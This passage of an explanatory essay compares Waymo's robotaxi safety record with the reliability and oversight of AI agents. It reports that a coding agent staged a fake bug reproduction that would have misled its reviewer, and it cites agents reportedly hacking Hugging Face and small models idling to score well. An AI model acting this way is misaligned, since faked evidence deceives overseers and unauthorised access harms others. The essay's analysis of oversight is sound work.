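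Both sides could commit to a prediction about Waymo's rate of assisted stops. One more nine of reliability, a tenfold improvement, would cut the rate from 4.9 to about 0.5 per thousand miles. That should happen by about the end of 2028 at the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, or by early 2032 at METR's pace. If the rate were still close to 4.9 in 2032, after several times as much driving, a cap on autonomy would look likely. But Waymo might also keep the rate high because help costs little, so outsiders would need to know how many of those stops the software could have resolved alone.

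### How good is good enough?

Requiring robotaxis never to fail in a new situation would be a mistake, because human drivers fail in them too. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, uses human drivers as the control group and notes that 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024. Crashes involving distracted drivers accounted for 3,208 of those deaths. Nobody seems to have measured how often people crash because a scene is new to them. They may plausibly handle novelty better than software does, but a fleet that handled it worse could still save many lives because it would have no drivers distracted by phones.

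But a better average may not be enough. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe car must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people or driving in ways that would count as negligent. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and robotaxis would kill 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 40 percent, but pedestrian deaths would double, and many people would reject that. Waymo's record shows no sign of such a shift, since its injury crashes with pedestrians are 93 percent below the benchmark.

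The requirement about negligence is harder for Waymo to meet. A driver who illegally passes a school bus can't escape a fine by pointing to years of safe driving. Applying the same rule to robotaxis would mean tolerating some failures in situations that a careful driver would also get wrong, but very few around school buses, traffic cones and police officers. This standard seems fairer than requiring only a good average or demanding perfection, and Waymo's recent recalls suggest that the company does not yet meet it.

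It is less clear whether people will accept fewer but stranger errors. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames resistance on the illusion that we are all above-average drivers. Someone who believes that will not be impressed by a car that beats the average. But the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, careful driver does gain less from switching than the headline figures suggest.

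Californians are taking record numbers of Waymo rides, so many people are evidently willing to ride in the cars. But some of the risks and disruption fall on people who didn't choose to ride. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation into disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Regulators also respond to incidents that don't appear in injury figures. California, for example, barred Waymo from freeways although nobody had been hurt on them.

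Some advocates think the benefits are already too large to justify waiting. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares robotaxis to a medical treatment that works so well that researchers stop the trial early rather than withhold it. The comparison is a good argument for more robotaxis on streets like those where they already drive. But Waymo's record on city streets doesn't show that its cars are safe on a snowy freeway, just as a drug trial in adults doesn't show that the drug is safe for children.

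## How far does the evidence carry over to other AI systems?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with several steps, such as fixing a bug or booking a trip, without a person directing each step. Companies increasingly want agents to work unsupervised, so people have started to ask whether rare failures will limit their autonomy permanently or only delay it. Driving has a longer public record than any other job given to AI in the open world, and people have used that record to predict how reliable agents will become and how soon.

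### What people infer from driving

In the best-known comparison, Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that serious software resembles driving because mistakes can do so much harm, and that agents therefore face the same slow march of nines. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, agrees, and thinks that going from 90 to 99 percent reliability is as hard as reaching 90 percent was. Gorman therefore doubts the assumption, common among people who see agents build a web browser that more or less works, that a dependable one is months away.

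In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took so long because developers could learn only slowly from experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But the process took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever an agent's errors have serious consequences, and think AI will transform the economy over decades.

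In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that agents' reliability lags behind their capability and that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, but still thinks the essay the post responds to understates AI's impact. These views are compatible, since AI could spread slowly in hospitals and quickly in offices.

Brooks argues more broadly that if self-driving is decades away, general human-level intelligence must be too, because a machine with that intelligence should be able to drive a car. He cites an estimate of 30 to 50 years from Urmson, the former head of Google's project. But if general AI would bring self-driving with it, any forecast for self-driving already has to include a guess about when general AI will arrive, so it can't also be independent evidence that general AI is far off.

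### Time, damage and stopping

The driving record is probably too pessimistic a guide to AI systems that have more time to respond. A car often has only a second or two, which limits how large a model it can use. Waymo finds that the models it uses to reason about strange scenes are too slow to control the car. Patel argued that most office work has no such limit, and Karpathy largely agreed. An agent that gets a puzzling instruction can spend ten minutes on it or consult a second model. The driving record is a better guide to jobs where events move quickly, such as financial trading. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.

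Software errors are also usually easier to undo than crashes. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, whereas physical AI has no "reload or refresh", as Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios. But some digital damage is permanent. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) warns that agents may overwrite files or leak private data, and nobody can take back a leak. Karpathy thinks the harm from a software error is "almost unbounded", because one security flaw can expose the records of millions of people.

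Someone also has to notice an error before undoing it. The chance to review work before it does harm may be the most important advantage that agents have over cars. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task in 100, and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of these mistakes in time. Only one task in 1,000 then goes wrong, which raises reliability from 99% to 99.9%. A robotaxi company can't add reliability this way, because nobody has time to check each turn of the wheel.

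The reviewer needs independent evidence, though. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking a coding agent to prove that it had found the change that caused a bug. The agent produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had staged it in an artificial browser environment, so a reviewer who relied on the video would have approved the wrong answer. The agent's next answer was correct, and Luu still thought the agent had saved a lot of time.

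Cars have an advantage in stopping because most roads have somewhere to pull over, although that can go very badly, as it did with Cruise's car. A chatbot can stop at any point without harm, but an agent that stops while moving a company's records to a new database may leave some in the old one and some in the new. Engineers can prevent this by keeping a copy or by making the change take effect only once it is complete. *Position* (2026) proposes a minimal risk condition for agents, in which a planned response restricts what the agent may do or hands control to a person when conditions fall outside the approved domain. That would limit further damage, but it would not recover payments the agent had already sent.

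### Exposure, breadth and general knowledge

Waymo's injury rates are calculated from miles driven and mandatory crash reports. AI agents have no unit equivalent to a mile. A task may be a one-line edit or a month's work, and outsiders rarely know how many tasks a company's agents attempt. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a well-documented incident like this doesn't give a failure rate without a count of comparable tasks that went well.

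Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that harm is much easier to trace to a product in transport than in social media, where researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to people. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They compare Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber, and argue that the safer companies did better commercially partly because they were safer. Four companies are a small sample, and GM had other reasons to close Cruise. Even if they are right, a careless company can lose business for causing harm only if people find out what its product did. The record of self-driving cars may therefore make overseeing AI agents look easier than it will be.

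Agents, however, are much easier to test. A developer can run an agent 300 times on copies of a task overnight. If it never fails, the rule of three puts its failure rate on tasks like that one below 1 percent. But the agent's next task may be quite different. Karpathy notes that driving is only one of thousands of things that people do, so general software work has "more surface area". Its long tail of rare cases is probably longer than driving's.

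Developers of other AI systems could limit the conditions in which their systems operate, as robotaxi companies did. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes an operational design domain for general AI systems, which would specify the application and the people involved, and says that AI auditors have neglected the idea. For a coding agent, the closest equivalent to a geofence is the list of files, accounts and commands it may use. Ordinary software can enforce that list without relying on the agent's judgement. But an agent can still do harm using only permitted commands, just as a robotaxi can meet roadworks on an approved street.

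Patel also objected that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build robust perception and some common sense, much of which general models now supply from the start. This would undercut much of the comparison, because giving an agent a new job might then be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy doubted that general models extend so well to new situations.

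The evidence from driving itself is mixed. Waymo's use of general models for scenes far outside its usual training data supports Patel. But *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) tested small language models that chose a simulated car's manoeuvres, and found that they often avoided collisions by slowing down or idling. Today's best models are far more capable, so the experiment is weak evidence of what general models can do. It is more useful as a warning about measurement, because a car that barely moved could still get a good success rate.

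### Lessons that transfer

One lesson from robotaxis that doesn't depend on these differences is that a good average can hide rare failures. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance argues that driving lagged behind language and image generation mainly because average performance, which researchers use to score most AI systems, is not enough on a road. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly argues that greater capability does not automatically make agents more consistent or better at recognising when they are likely to fail.

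Suppose two agents each succeed on 80 percent of attempts. One always fails on the same fifth of tasks, while the other fails at random. If each tries every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80 percent of tasks, but the second does so on only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, but this wouldn't work for the second, because its failures don't depend on the task.

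Rare failures also become frequent at scale, for both agents and cars. Patel said a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. If a coding agent made one catastrophic mistake every seven years of work, a company running 1,000 copies at a human pace would have one about every two and a half days.

Developers of agents should also expect some fixes to fail in ordinary use, as Waymo's first school-bus repair did. Waymo says that driving without a person reveals situations that simulations and human supervisors "might unconsciously smooth over". A programmer who tidies up an agent's work may hide its weaknesses in the same way, so a good record under supervision is only partial evidence that the agent can work without it. Even a successful fix may not last. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that a model can become less accurate as the world changes, for example when a fleet moves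 to a city with different buses. The websites and programs that agents use may change much more often than buses do.

Common-mode failures could be worse for agents than for cars. A fault in Waymo's software stays in Waymo's fleet, but many companies build agents on the same few models, so one fault could affect many unrelated businesses. Developers usually leave some randomness in a model's answers, so its copies don't all respond identically, but they can still share a blind spot. Copies are also cheap to run, as Patel pointed out, because nobody has to build a car for each one. Waymo's fleet took almost three years to grow tenfold. A software company could expand that much in days, leaving very little time to find a flaw while only a few customers are exposed to it.

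Human backup is likely to have familiar problems too. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses software entrepreneur Boris Tane's proposal to let AI agents respond first when a computer system breaks down. The agents would gather the evidence and call an engineer only for something "genuinely novel". Hochstein, who studies such incidents, expects strange new ones, partly because agents are so complex.

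Tane's plan closely resembles remote assistance for robotaxis. It works only if the agent can tell when a problem is new, and some of Waymo's cars failed to recognise freeway construction zones. A large outage could also make hundreds of agents call for help at once, as the San Francisco blackout did with Waymo's cars. The engineers would then face the hardest cases with less recent practice, because agents had been handling the easy ones. If they relied on evidence the agents had assembled, they could also be misled, as Luu nearly was.

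### Why the timetable doesn't transfer

Driving is a poor guide to how quickly agents will improve. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Driving has improved much more slowly, doubling only about every 20 months on METR's measure.

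The success rate rose more than sixteenfold, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, so the best agent is still short of its first nine, or 90 percent reliability. Completing projects also doesn't show that an agent is safe unsupervised. A client can reject a bad design before using it, and the score doesn't measure what the agent would do with access to the client's bank account.

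Karpathy's forecast went out of date within months. In October 2025 he predicted a "decade of agents", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. By December he was delegating 80 percent of his coding to an agent, and Fortune (2026) quotes him saying in March that he had typed hardly any code since. But The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work* reports that he still thinks agents need human judgement and oversight. He was wrong about how soon agents would be useful under supervision, and supervised use is closer to driver assistance than to a robotaxi. His argument about nines is mainly about when supervision can end, which his experience since then does not settle.

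Self-driving cars also spread slowly for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Brooks says that hardware takes even longer than software to adopt at scale, and recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. If he is right, agents should spread faster than robotaxis. They may still take years to reach some workplaces, since software can also spread slowly. Brooks notes that Microsoft did not adopt the free operating system Linux until 2012, 21 years after work on Linux began.

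*The AI Progress Paradox* argues that the full difficulty of some problems, including self-driving and general AI, becomes clear only gradually. This is a good reason to distrust confident early forecasts, but it doesn't show how many years to add to them. Sullivan's prediction that AI will plateau, based on Waymo's trouble with roadworks, has the same weakness. The recall shows that Waymo had not solved the problem, but we can't infer from it how long a solution will take, let alone how long other kinds of AI will need.

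In *Self-driving car bets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a more modest conclusion. The slow progress of self-driving made Christiano expect advanced AI somewhat later, but still put the chance of radical change by 2033 at 30 percent or more. One reason was that people working on self-driving had tended to think a 30 percent chance of success by July 2023 was too high, while the AI researchers Christiano most respected thought 30 percent by July 2033 was too low. Insiders can be wrong, as many of the early robotaxi forecasts were, but it seems right to treat driving as one piece of evidence among several. Wiblin still counts the gap between tidy tests and messy real work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI. Researchers are trying to measure it more directly, for example by letting AI managers run a real café and shop, which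 involves dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.
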